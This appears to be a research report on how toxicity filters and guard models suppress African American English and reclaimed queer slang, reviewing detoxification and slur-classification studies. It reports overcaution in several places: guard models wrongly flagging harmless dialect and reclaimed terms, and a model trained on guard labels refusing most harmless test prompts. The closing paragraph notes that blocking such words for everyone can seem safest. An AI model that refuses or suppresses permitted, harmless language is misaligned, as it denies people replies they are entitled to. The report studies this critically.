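Suppose 80 percent of a model's drafts are in AAE and 20 percent in SAE, and the classifier always gives SAE drafts the lower toxicity score. The filter then returns an AAE draft only if all ten are in AAE. The chance of that is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the user gets SAE about 89 percent of the time. In general, if a share q of the drafts is in AAE and the model writes n of them,

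share of SAE replies = 1 − q^n

| Number of drafts | SAE replies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

Only the order of the scores matters, so a difference of 0.01 has the same effect as a difference of 0.5, as long as it always favors SAE. With GeDi at a moderate ω, though, a difference of 0.01 would change little.

A real classifier would not always rank an SAE draft first, because drafts also differ in content. If dialect determined the ranking for half of the prompts and had no influence on the rest, the top-ranked draft would be in SAE about 55 percent of the time, still well above the 20 percent without a filter.

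The outcome also depends heavily on the model that writes the drafts. If 95 percent of its drafts were in AAE, choosing among ten of them would produce SAE only 40 percent of the time, even with the extreme classifier. If all of its drafts were in AAE, ranking could not produce SAE.

Ranking alone always gives the user a reply, because even among ten toxic drafts it selects the least toxic. Xu and colleagues found that ranking did poorly on toxic openings because their model rarely wrote a nontoxic continuation to choose. To avoid this, a developer can add a cutoff and return nothing when every draft's score exceeds it, which makes suppression possible.

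### Guard models that block

Guard models assess a text, and the application then determines what happens next. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes the outputs of several widely used systems. Llama Guard 3 returns "safe" or "unsafe" and a category of harm. ShieldGemma returns the probability that the text violates a written policy, based on how likely the model is to answer "Yes" rather than "No". A probability above 0.5 counts as a violation. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation returns a score for each category of harm, so the result depends on the cutoffs someone sets.

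A filter can remove dialect because the guard misapplies its policy or because of where the cutoff is set. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists "offensive language" among the unethical acts that its guard should detect, next to hate speech, insults and threats. Habitual *be* does not violate that policy, but a guard that has learned to associate AAE with offensiveness could still flag it.

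Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or the application. The application treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. If the guard labels a harmless AAE reply controversial, the mode alone determines whether the user sees it. The mode also has a large effect on test scores. On a measure that combines misses and false positives, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 81.3 out of 100 in loose mode and 68.8 in strict mode on one set of test prompts. On another set, whose labels follow a stricter policy, it scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode.

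Blocking can change the mix of AAE and SAE replies that users see, even though it doesn't turn any individual reply into SAE. Suppose a model writes 80 harmless replies in AAE and 20 in SAE, and the guard wrongly blocks 30 percent of the AAE replies and 5 percent of the SAE ones. Users then see 56 replies in AAE and 19 in SAE, so the AAE share falls only from 80 to about 75 percent. A study that examined only the delivered text would find this small shift but miss the 24 blocked AAE replies.

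If the application instead asks the model for a new reply after each block until one passes, every user gets an answer. On average, 75 percent of those answers are in AAE. The guard and its error rates are the same as before, but some AAE replies are now replaced by replies that are not in AAE.

### Checking text as it streams

Chatbots usually display text while they are still writing it. A guard that needs the complete response must either delay the display or risk flagging text the user has already read. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lists Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as guards that can't check individual tokens as the model writes them.

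A streaming guard checks a response while the model is writing it. *FreoStream* (2026) defines a procedure in which the guard receives the user's request and the response so far after each new token, and labels that token safe or unsafe. The model continues unless the token is labeled unsafe, in which case the software stops the response. Qwen3Guard's streaming version raises an alarm only when it flags two tokens in a row, which prevents some false alarms.

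In an example from *ADTGuard* (2026), a model was writing personalized taunts that it presented as lighthearted humor, and the risk score rose as they accumulated. The score passed 0.5 at token 105 of 236, which was only a formatting mark, and the software released the first 104 tokens and withheld the rest. This interruption may have been justified, but a false alarm caused by dialect would look the same to the user, who would get the first part of an answer and no explanation in the text.

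Streaming guards classify a sentence before it is finished. The constructed AAE sentence "He bad as hell on that piano" is praise, but a guard that has processed only "He bad as hell" lacks the words that make this clear. *FreoStream* attributes the blocking of sensitive but harmless text to this lack of later context. *SentGuard* (2026) attributes frequent false positives to token-by-token checks and proposes checking whole sentences, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard's streaming version relies too heavily on the meaning of individual tokens. All three papers propose competing guards, which is an incentive to stress these faults. But the Qwen report also finds that the streaming version scores about two points lower on average than the full-response version, and partly attributes the gap to limited context.

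Frequent checks also give errors more chances to occur, so a small difference in the error rate per token can become a large difference per response. If a guard raised false alarms independently on one token in 1,000, it would interrupt 26 percent of harmless 300-token responses. If the rate were two in 1,000 for AAE, the guard would interrupt 45 percent of those in AAE. These percentages are probably too high for a real guard, because neighboring tokens get similar scores, which makes false alarms cluster in fewer responses.

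A streaming guard can also learn the errors of a larger guard that labels its training data. To label individual tokens, the Qwen team cut responses off at various points, had several models continue them, and used their full-response guard to judge the results. They labeled a token unsafe if at least 85 percent of the continuations were judged unsafe or controversial and a separate model also judged the text up to that point unsafe. The second condition should keep a harmless AAE opening from being labeled unsafe just because models tend to continue it with abuse. It doesn't help if the guard and the separate model both mistake the AAE itself for abuse.

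### Rewriting after an alarm

A safety filter can replace flagged text instead of ending the response. *CARE*, also from the Qwen team, hides the newest 40 tokens from the user while a guard checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the text, the software deletes the hidden tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and has it write that part again, up to five times. The user sees only the version that remains.

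*CARE* can guide the rewrite by telling the model that it may have written something inappropriate and asking for a brief self-criticism. The model then continues from that criticism. If the filter wrongly flags harmless AAE, the model would continue from an apology, probably in formal SAE. This is a guess, because the *CARE* experiments measured harmfulness, quality and waiting time but not dialect.

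*CARE* also compared a filter that is always on with one that rewrites text only when a guard flags it. The always-on filter subtracted an uncensored model's scores at every word, much as DExperts subtracts those of its anti-expert. At full strength, it reduced harmful responses from 12.28 to 6.55 percent, but its responses almost never beat GPT-4o's in a quality comparison. When the same subtraction was applied only to flagged text, 4.57 percent of responses were harmful and about half beat GPT-4o's. This suggests that rewriting on demand would leave AAE unchanged unless the guard flags it, whereas an always-on filter changes the probabilities of every word.

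### What deployed systems use

Companies don't publish every part of their filters, but public documents from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe safety training combined with classifiers or guard models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to respond safely and adding classifiers in production. OpenAI ran its main safety tests without the system-level safeguards, so the results, including those on refusals of harmless requests, don't show how often the added filters make mistakes. Chance and Chang report that online platforms are replacing Perspective API with large language models that apply a written policy.

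Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes another form of substitution. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request, a different model, Opus 5, answers in place of Fable 5. As a safety margin, the classifier deliberately catches some requests that are very likely harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed it, which reduced these switches by about 85 percent in the company's tests. This filter has nothing to do with dialect, but if a company handled offensive language the same way, a false alarm on AAE would give the user a reply in whatever variety of English the second model tends to write.

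Speed and access help explain why guards are popular. Krause and colleagues found that a version of GPT-2 took 0.060 seconds per token alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. A guard needs only the text, while PPLM needs access to the model's hidden states and reweighting needs its word probabilities, which companies often don't share with outside developers. Experiments with GeDi and PPLM are therefore better evidence of what a biased score can do than of what current chatbots do.

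Developers can also use a guard's safety labels to train a model. The Qwen team rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, only for responses that Qwen3Guard labeled safe. In the model's non-thinking mode, refusals on the test prompts rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. Of the 2,210 prompts, 210 were harmless, and if the rate covers the whole set, the model refused at least 135 of them. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3 percent, and a separate guard rated 98.1 percent of responses safe. If the guard used in training penalized AAE, the model could learn to avoid the dialect.

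## What experiments on detoxified models found

A biased toxicity score makes African American English (AAE) less likely. The model may then write fluent Standard American English (SAE) instead, or it may write something off-topic or incoherent. Both outcomes are bad for AAE speakers, but only the first is a push toward prestigious English. The main experiments, from 2021, give fairly good evidence that detoxified models got worse at AAE, but much weaker evidence about what they wrote in its place.

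### The loss of AAE

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model, in four ways. Three are decoding-time filters: PPLM, GeDi and a ranking filter. The fourth, domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), trains the model further on nontoxic text so that it produces toxic language less often. All four methods used training data from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. Xu and colleagues left out comments that 10 to 50 percent of raters had called toxic, which left only the clearer cases.

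The experiments first measured perplexity on existing tweets. One set contained nontoxic tweets in standard English, another AAE versions of the same tweets, and a third 1,000 nontoxic tweets with identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxification raised perplexity on all three, but more on the AAE and identity tweets. Under PPLM, it rose 2.1-fold on the standard tweets and 4.3-fold on the identity tweets. The identity tweets were a separate collection, so some of that difference may come from their topics. The comparison between AAE and standard English is more reliable because the tweets have the same content.

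The gap also grew with the strength of the filter. Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets as on the standard ones. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's filter strength, ω, the ratio rose to almost 400.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) found a similar pattern by filtering the training data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, they removed documents with high Perspective scores from C4, a large collection of web text, and trained new models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The strictest filter kept only 22 percent of the documents.

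Welbl and colleagues reported loss, the logarithm of perplexity. The model trained on all of C4 had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, or perplexities of about 252 and 118. Training on filtered data raised the loss on both, but more on AAE. The comparison may understate the damage, because the makers of C4 had already removed pages containing words from a list of swear words and slurs. They also tested PPLM and a ranking filter, but measured the loss on AAE only for the models trained on filtered data. Their dialect result is therefore direct evidence about filtering training data by toxicity score, and only indirect evidence about decoding-time filters.

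### How far to trust the perplexity figures

Part of the increase came from the type of text rather than the dialect because, as Xu and colleagues point out, their methods learned from comments and were then tested on tweets. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) show how large such an effect can be in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*. On Wikipedia articles, which are in formal standard English, they measured a perplexity of 22.8 for the original GPT-2 Large and 45,707 with DExperts, the method that compares an "expert" and an "anti-expert". They attribute the jump mainly to training the expert and anti-expert on online comments.

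Xu and colleagues used tweets for both varieties, so the change from training comments to tweets can't easily explain the whole AAE gap. It could explain some of it if AAE tweets are less like those comments than standard English tweets are.

The DExperts result also shows that a model can assign tiny probabilities to somebody else's text and still write well, so this kind of perplexity is a poor guide to the model's own output. When people rated the models' output for fluency, DExperts scored 3.71 out of 5, against 3.86 for ordinary GPT-2. Even the perplexity of a model's own output is an unreliable measure of quality. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) describes a method whose output had 109 percent higher perplexity than that of DExperts, although human raters found it at least comparable in fluency.

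GeDi's ratio of almost 400 needs especially careful interpretation, because a few very improbable words can dominate perplexity, and GeDi makes some words very improbable at high strength. In an invented example, a tweet has ten tokens, and GeDi's guide gives one of them a 0.2 probability of being nontoxic, while the other nine keep roughly their old probabilities. At ω = 30, GeDi multiplies that one token's weight by 0.2³⁰, or about 10⁻²¹, which raises the perplexity of the whole tweet more than a hundredfold. At ω = 0.3, the same token raises it by about 5 percent.

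The word would practically disappear from the output long before its probability fell that far, so above a certain filter strength, the ratio keeps climbing while the model's writing hardly changes. The figure supports the claim that a stronger filter is worse for AAE, but not that the output is hundreds of times worse.

The choice of filter strength also makes it hard to relate the study's perplexity results to its human judgments. The main perplexity comparison used GeDi at ω = 0.3, but Xu and colleagues otherwise kept each method's original settings, so the GeDi text that people judged probably came from a filter a hundred times as strong.

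Xu and colleagues reported no perplexity for the ranking filter. It is possible to calculate one for the model and filter together, but Welbl and colleagues proved that even this can miss a severe bias. They considered a filter that accepts a rejected kind of text with some small probability ε. The probability that the system produces a given text of n tokens is then at least ε times what it was before. Spread over n tokens, the loss can rise by at most

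increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

Suppose a filter lets through only one in 100 million AAE drafts, so that users practically never see one. For an AAE text of 100 tokens, the formula limits the increase in loss to 18.4 / 100, or about 0.18, so perplexity rises by at most 20 percent. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss can demonstrate bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

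### What the models wrote instead

Several measures could help to distinguish degraded output from standardized output:

| Measure | If AAE gives way to broken text | If AAE gives way to fluent SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on existing AAE text | Rises | Rises |
| Raters' scores for fluency and topic | Fall | Stay about the same |
| Raters' scores for matching the prompt's style | Fall | Fall |
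| Perplexity of the output, scored by an ordinary model | Usually rises | Probably falls |

The first measure gives the same result either way, so the perplexity experiments on tweets can't tell the two apart.

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' output with ordinary GPT-2's. The models continued the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 standard English tweets, adding 30 tokens to each. For each pair of continuations, three workers chose which was less toxic, more fluent, more on topic and closer to the opening in style.

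All four methods reduced toxicity, but usually reduced quality too. More than 80 percent of the workers found GeDi's text less topical than GPT-2's, and they judged the text from every method except DAPT less fluent. The detoxified models did worse after AAE openings on all three measures of quality, and topicality dropped the most. Workers preferred GeDi's text on topicality only half as often after AAE openings as after standard ones. In the table, this pattern fits a shift toward broken text better than a shift toward fluent SAE.

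The style question came closest to testing for standardization. The instructions to workers defined style as tone, word choice, grammar and sentence structure, and included a rule that a colloquial opening should not get an encyclopedic or overly formal continuation. But in one worked example, a continuation counted as closer in style because the alternative was "essentially gibberish". A low style score could therefore mean that the text was too formal, had lost its AAE grammar, or made no sense.

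The sample was also small. Each comparison used one randomly selected method, so if each opening appeared in only one comparison, there were about a dozen AAE openings per method.

Xu and colleagues printed one pair of openings with all the continuations. In both versions, the writer confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman and tells him something about being a virgin. After the standard version, PPLM continued with "in order to get him to leave me alone", which makes sense. After the AAE version, the methods produced the following:

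- DAPT: "in a dress because I'm in my 60s"
- PPLM: "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'"
- GeDi: "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u"

The DAPT and PPLM continuations have standard grammar, though PPLM's is casual. Neither contains clear AAE features, so detoxification may have removed the dialect along with the meaning. But neither is prestigious English, and GeDi's continuation isn't standard English.

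The two openings differ in more than dialect. The AAE version has the n-word ending in *-a* where the standard one has "guy", which makes a filter more likely to intervene. It also capitalizes "Virgin", which may be why two of the four continuations mention heaven. If many of the other AAE openings contained slurs, the crowdworkers' results reflect those slurs as well as the grammar.

Welbl and colleagues found much less degradation. Their raters judged 98 percent of the ordinary model's continuations comprehensible and 92 percent consistent with the opening in style and topic. The figures were 98 and 93 percent with the ranking filter, and 98 and 96 percent with PPLM. The researchers removed PPLM's most repetitive texts before the raters saw them, which helped its score. The openings came from general web text rather than AAE tweets, so these ratings don't contradict the earlier result on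 AAE.

They do suggest that filtering doesn't have to make text incoherent. A weak model under a strong filter may have few sensible alternatives to the words the filter removes. A better model could more easily produce a fluent continuation, which would probably be in SAE if that is the variety it produces best. Standardization may therefore be a bigger risk in current models than in GPT-2 medium, but these experiments can't confirm that.

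Another of Welbl and colleagues' tests did use AAE tweets as openings. The ordinary model wrote 25 continuations for each opening, and Perspective rated at least one of them toxic for 72 percent of the AAE openings and 59 percent of the white-aligned ones. The strictest filtering of the training data cut these figures to 22 and 14 percent. Human raters judged 100 continuations in each condition and saw no such gap. Their average toxicity scores for the ordinary model were 0.11 after AAE openings and 0.10 after white-aligned ones, and with filtering they were 0.02 and 0.04, differences within the margin of error. A filter that relies on scores like Perspective's would probably intervene more often after AAE openings, even when people find the continuations equally harmless.

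### A result that could be standardization

Yang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a replication. They gave GPT-2 Large 2,019 pairs of AAE and SAE openings from the same source that Xu and colleagues had used, and generated 25 continuations for each. They then measured the perplexity of the output, which estimates how predictable an ordinary GPT-2 model finds the new text:

| Method | After SAE openings | After AAE openings | Ratio |
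|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 60.2 | 2.3 |
| DAPT | 38.2 | 51.4 | 1.3 |
| DExperts | 33.8 | 73.1 | 2.2 |
| UDDIA-t | 22.6 | 28.2 | 1.2 |

The ratio did not grow under any of the methods, unlike in the earlier study, but the two studies measured different things. With DExperts, the output became less predictable after both kinds of opening, which looks like mild degradation.

UDDIA-t, Yang and colleagues' own method, adjusts some of the model's parameters while the model writes, using a toxicity classifier as a guide. The software then uses the original model to measure the finished text's perplexity, or how unpredictable it is. If the perplexity is too high, the model generates the text again with a smaller adjustment. This repeats until the perplexity falls below a threshold or there are no adjustments left to try, in which case the software keeps the most predictable version.

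With this method, the perplexity after AAE openings fell from 60.2 to 28.2, close to the figure for unfiltered GPT-2 Large after SAE openings. Yang and colleagues interpret the fall as better fluency. But AAE itself has higher perplexity than SAE under GPT-2, so a switch from AAE to SAE would also lower the figure, as would duller or more repetitive text. The experiment did not measure the dialect of the output, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

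The rewriting step could favor SAE even if the toxicity classifier had no bias against AAE. Each rewrite searches for text that the original model predicts well, and good AAE is less likely to pass that test than good SAE. UDDIA-t took 1.12 seconds per token after AAE openings and 0.74 after SAE ones, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that it rewrote the text more often after AAE. This difference is the best hint of standardization in the early experiments, and counting AAE features in the continuations would be enough to check it.

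### Tests on newer models

Work on newer models is relevant to the question but does not repeat Xu and colleagues' experiment. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, tested a filter on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. The filter makes small changes to the numbers that represent the user's prompt until the continuation's toxicity score falls below 0.5. Their main comparison plots toxicity against perplexity, used as a measure of fluency. A switch from AAE to SAE would not worsen either score and could even count as an improvement.

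The 0.5 cutoff could also affect the dialects unequally. Welbl and colleagues found that 27.9 percent of AAE tweets scored above 0.5 on Perspective, compared with 15.4 percent of white-aligned tweets. If a model's continuations resembled those tweets, the filter would intervene almost twice as often on AAE.

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version that lacks its safety measures. Both answered the same multiple-choice questions in AAE and explained their answers. Accuracy was almost identical, at 47.8 percent for the ordinary model and 47.3 percent for the uncensored one. On a readability scale where higher scores mean shorter sentences and words, the ordinary model's explanations scored 57.3 and the uncensored model's 63.6.

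The safeguarded model wrote in a somewhat more complex style, which might reflect a push toward formal English. But Zhou and colleagues had told both models to explain their answers in SAE, so the test could not detect a change of dialect. They also ran this comparison only on AAE questions, so the uncensored model may write more plainly regardless of the question's dialect. The safeguards were part of the model itself, so the result provides little evidence about a filter added afterward.

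*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) found that models removed a significantly higher proportion of toxic language when they rewrote AAE as mainstream English than when they did the reverse. This shows that standardizing a text can make it less toxic, at least by the study's measure, but it doesn't establish that detoxifying a text standardizes it.

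### What is still unproved

None of these experiments compared how often a model used forms such as habitual *be*, *finna* or double negatives with and without a filter, so they can't show whether a filter replaces AAE grammar with SAE grammar. The evidence on formality is even weaker, because the crowdworkers' style question mixed formality with grammar and coherence, and the readability test involved no added filter.

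A better test would examine what the model writes after an AAE opening. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) does this with excerpts from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a collection of recorded interviews with AAE speakers. Models write the next turn, and the study examines whether they adapt to the speaker or default to mainstream English. To test a filter, researchers would need to run the same model with and without it, because *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that most models prefer SAE even with no filter. They would also need to rate the replies for coherence. If the filtered replies contained fewer AAE features but made just as much sense, that would be good evidence of standardization.

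## Reclaimed slurs and other in-group language

Sabadin and colleagues quote two sentences from *HateCheck* (2020), a test set for hate-speech detectors: "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights." Both are in standard English. The first is an attack and the second is not, but a filter that reacts mainly to the word *queer* will penalize both. Filters can therefore suppress some of a community's vocabulary even when they don't penalize its grammar.

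Most research on this problem tests programs that classify social media posts. It gives good evidence that these programs flag posts containing slurs too often, but only indirect evidence about what people lose when a model writes for them.

### How one word can attack or affirm

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes a slur as a word that both picks out a group and expresses an attitude toward it. People who reclaim a slur still use it to refer to the group, but with pride or affection instead of contempt.

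Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, use the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two forms of reclamation. In pride reclamation, the word expresses pride in belonging to the group and becomes an acceptable name for it, as has largely happened with *queer*. In insular reclamation, members use the word to express camaraderie, but it remains an unacceptable name for the group, as with the n-word. The difference matters for a filter because the acceptability of the n-word depends heavily on who is speaking, while *queer* in an essay on gay history is acceptable almost regardless of who asked for the essay.

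Reclamation can also be incomplete. Dorn and colleagues note that *queer* is now among the LGBTQ+ slurs least likely to offend, while *dyke* is still taboo, even though Dyke March organizers aim partly to reclaim it. Small differences in form can matter too. One person Chance and colleagues interviewed about the n-word said the version ending in *-er* signals malice more strongly than the one ending in *-a*.

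Words used as slurs also have harmless uses besides reclamation. People quote a slur to condemn it or to recall being called one, and in Britain *fag* also means a cigarette.

Mock impoliteness also depends on context, but it doesn't need a slur. Speakers exchange apparent insults that both sides understand as play. In queer slang, *reading* someone means pointing out their flaws, often playfully, and *throwing shade* means insulting them subtly. A drag queen who tells a friend, "That wig looked better on the dog," is joking, but the same remark from a stranger could be bullying. According to Dorn and colleagues, many trans and non-binary communities use mock impoliteness to build solidarity and to make members more resilient to discrimination.

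### What earlier tests found

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity-scoring service. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary of the study, a significant number of the queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Dias Oliva and colleagues argued that the service was mistaking mock impoliteness for hostility. The comparison suggests that rudeness is a poor guide to harm. It doesn't prove that the service failed at what it was built to do, because toxicity scores mainly measure rudeness and a white nationalist can be polite.

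*HateCheck* tested four hate speech detectors, including two commercial services, on sentences containing slurs that Black people, gay people and women have reclaimed. Members of those groups judged every sentence realistic. The detectors correctly classified only about 18 to 40 percent of the sentences as non-hateful, and the commercial services did worst. The same detectors handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, so strong language in general was not the problem. Their training data probably included many examples of friendly swearing and few of friendly slurs.

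Sabadin and colleagues ran the *HateCheck* sentences through the smallest Qwen3Guard, a guard model from 2025, and it still wrongly flagged 52 percent of the reclaimed slurs. That is an improvement, but the sentences have been public since 2021, so the guard may have seen them in training.

Dorn and colleagues examined whether detectors do better when they know who is speaking. They took 109 tweets containing slurs, written by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and made eight versions of each, with a different slur in each version. Six transgender and non-binary annotators rated 15.5 percent of these versions harmful if a member of the targeted group had written them, and 82.4 percent harmful if an outsider had.

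The researchers tested two toxicity classifiers and three language models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral). They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are harmful with the share of harmful posts that the model flags, and has a maximum of 1. For posts by insiders, the best language model scored 0.36 with basic instructions and 0.39 when the researchers added to the prompt that an insider had written the post. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised Llama 2's score to 0.53.

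The lowest scores came from 464 sentences with clear signs of an insider's voice, such as "some of us". No system had an F1 score above 0.24 on them. These scores make the systems look worse than they are, because F1 is always low when almost nothing is harmful and a model raises even a moderate number of false alarms. The published figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 sentences were harmful, and that Llama 2 wrongly flagged roughly 45 percent of the harmless ones with basic instructions and about 15 percent once it had the author's identity and the worked examples. With those additions, it caught 11 of the harmful sentences instead of 13.

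The language models' scores depended on the particular slur much more than the annotators' judgments did. The slur used to fill the blank, one of eight, accounted for at least 19 percent of the variation in the models' scores under basic instructions, but at most 5 percent of the variation in the annotators' judgments. The error rates probably don't apply to ordinary posts, because Dorn and colleagues deliberately picked tweets that a toxicity classifier had rated as highly toxic.

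### Slang that contains no slur

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) covers queer slang more broadly, with 3,405 harmless sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles that use more than 500 terms. One researcher labeled most of them, and 33 volunteers who checked a sample mostly agreed that the sentences were harmless.

The team then ran the sentences through two toxicity classifiers. One, which developers use to clean the Dolma collection of training text, flagged 7.81 percent. The other, a version of HateBERT trained to detect implicit hate, flagged 31.16 percent. Given this fourfold difference, a developer's choice of classifier could matter more than anything particular to queer slang. Veloso and colleagues had no matching set of sentences in other slang, so the percentages don't show whether classifiers flag queer slang more often than other slang.

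Within the collection, sentences with reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, but some terms that aren't slurs scored just as high. These included *throw shade* and *drag family*, which come from drag culture and have historical ties to Black and Latine communities, and *cunty*, a compliment in queer slang that the classifiers may have scored as the misogynistic insult.

Veloso and colleagues also found that small language models were worse at predicting the sentences when the slang came from Black and Latine communities than when it had no listed ethnicity. Such models may seldom write these terms even without a filter, and a filter that penalizes the terms would make them rarer still.

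### How far insiders agree

Asking community members seems the obvious way to correct a detector. In *IYKYK*, Chance and colleagues tried this with 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) and the b-word (*bitch*). Each slur had six to nine annotators, 21 in total, from communities that have reclaimed it. The researchers interviewed seven of the annotators afterward.

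The annotators rarely agreed. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed, if the author is an insider? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Should a moderator remove it as hate speech, if the author is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
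| Should a moderator remove it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Readers disagreed partly because they lacked context. One post, using the b-word for women, said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Readers also disagreed about the words themselves. A trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as the language of cisgender gay men. Others had grown up outside the United States with different slurs and rules for using them.

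The study probably understates how much annotators can agree. Chance and colleagues deliberately gave them no training, and chose many posts because a classifier had rated them as either very toxic or not toxic at all. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a detailed definition of harm and posts picked as plausibly friendly. Those annotators agreed on 83 percent of the posts when they assumed an insider had written them, though the researchers discarded 88 cases in which one annotator said "harmful" and another said "harmless", which may have raised the figure.

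Knowing more about a post's author may make reclaimed terms easier to recognize. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026), 165 native speakers judged whether posts used LGBTQ+ terms in a reclaimed way. Agreement was 0.60 for Italian and 0.30 for Spanish, where posts came with the author's profile description, and 0.16 for English, where they did not. However, the posts and annotators also differed between languages, and many annotators were outsiders.

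*IYKYK* also compared Perspective's scores for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report each post. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators assumed that the author was Black, but only 0.14 when they assumed that the author was an outsider. Perspective gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40, in effect treating everyone who used the word as an outsider. The gaps are rough because a Perspective score isn't really a percentage of people, but the contrast is large. For the f-word, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.30.

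### An audit of eight newer systems

Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to test systems that might replace Perspective. Four of the systems were moderation tools: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation. The others were general-purpose language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a Llama model trained on chatbot conversations. Chance and Chang compared each system's label, reclaimed or derogatory, with the *IYKYK* annotators' majority view.

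Across all three slurs, agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the n-word, nearly every score was negative, and the best was 0.04. About 59 percent of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt. As a group, moderation tools did no better than general-purpose models.

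WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as a harmful request. Llama Guard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word, almost always as hate. Its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of characteristics such as race. Friendly use among insiders does neither, so these flags seem to misapply the policy.

The agreement scores are less reliable than they look. The annotators judged reclamation assuming that the author was an insider, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models to assume this, so people and models were answering different questions. The annotators also agreed with each other about the n-word no more than they would by chance, so even a system that understood the word well couldn't be expected to match their majority view.

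This also complicates the finding that systems do worst on language from Black communities. People and systems both agreed most on the b-word and least on the n-word. Chance and Chang suggest that the systems reflect a wider bias toward the language of dominant groups, though they say their data can't establish the cause. Noisier labels could explain part of the pattern. The WildGuard result is more reliable, because a tool that flags nearly everything is not distinguishing friendly uses from hostile ones, whichever labels are right.

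Chance and Chang also tested whether written instructions would help. ShieldGemma's standard hate-speech policy names racial slurs as a violation. They added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. On average, the probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones:

| Slur | Fall for reclaimed posts | Fall for derogatory posts |
|---|---|---|
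| N-word | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| B-word | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.13 | 0.06 |

ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. For the n-word, though, the exception worked much like a more lenient cutoff, letting through more friendly posts but also more attacks. The overall averages suggest it was slightly more selective than that. Since ShieldGemma flags anything above 0.5, lowering a post's score by 0.13 clears it only if it had scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

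Chance and Chang put definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use in the prompt for the general-purpose models. This improved the verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those of the two Llama models. The models' explanations also started to repeat the wording of the definitions. For example, *reclamatory* became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a post was derogatory. In some of those explanations, the models may have used the word only to say that the use was not reclamatory, so this is weak evidence of poor reasoning.

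The audit used only one set of definitions, and most of its systems date from 2024. All but OpenAI's are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and much stronger models are now available. WildGuard's makers designed it for conversations with chatbots, so a standalone tweet is an unusual input. These results are a reason for caution about reusing such tools on social media, but they are weaker evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

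### When nobody can check who is asking

Even with perfect data on how reclamation works, a model would often have no reliable information about who was speaking. Anyone can type "I'm gay" before asking a chatbot for a page of slurs, and then send the page to a gay classmate. Members of a group also disagree about reclaimed slurs, so a developer who allows one overrules the members who object. Blocking the word for everyone and accepting the false positives can therefore seem safest.

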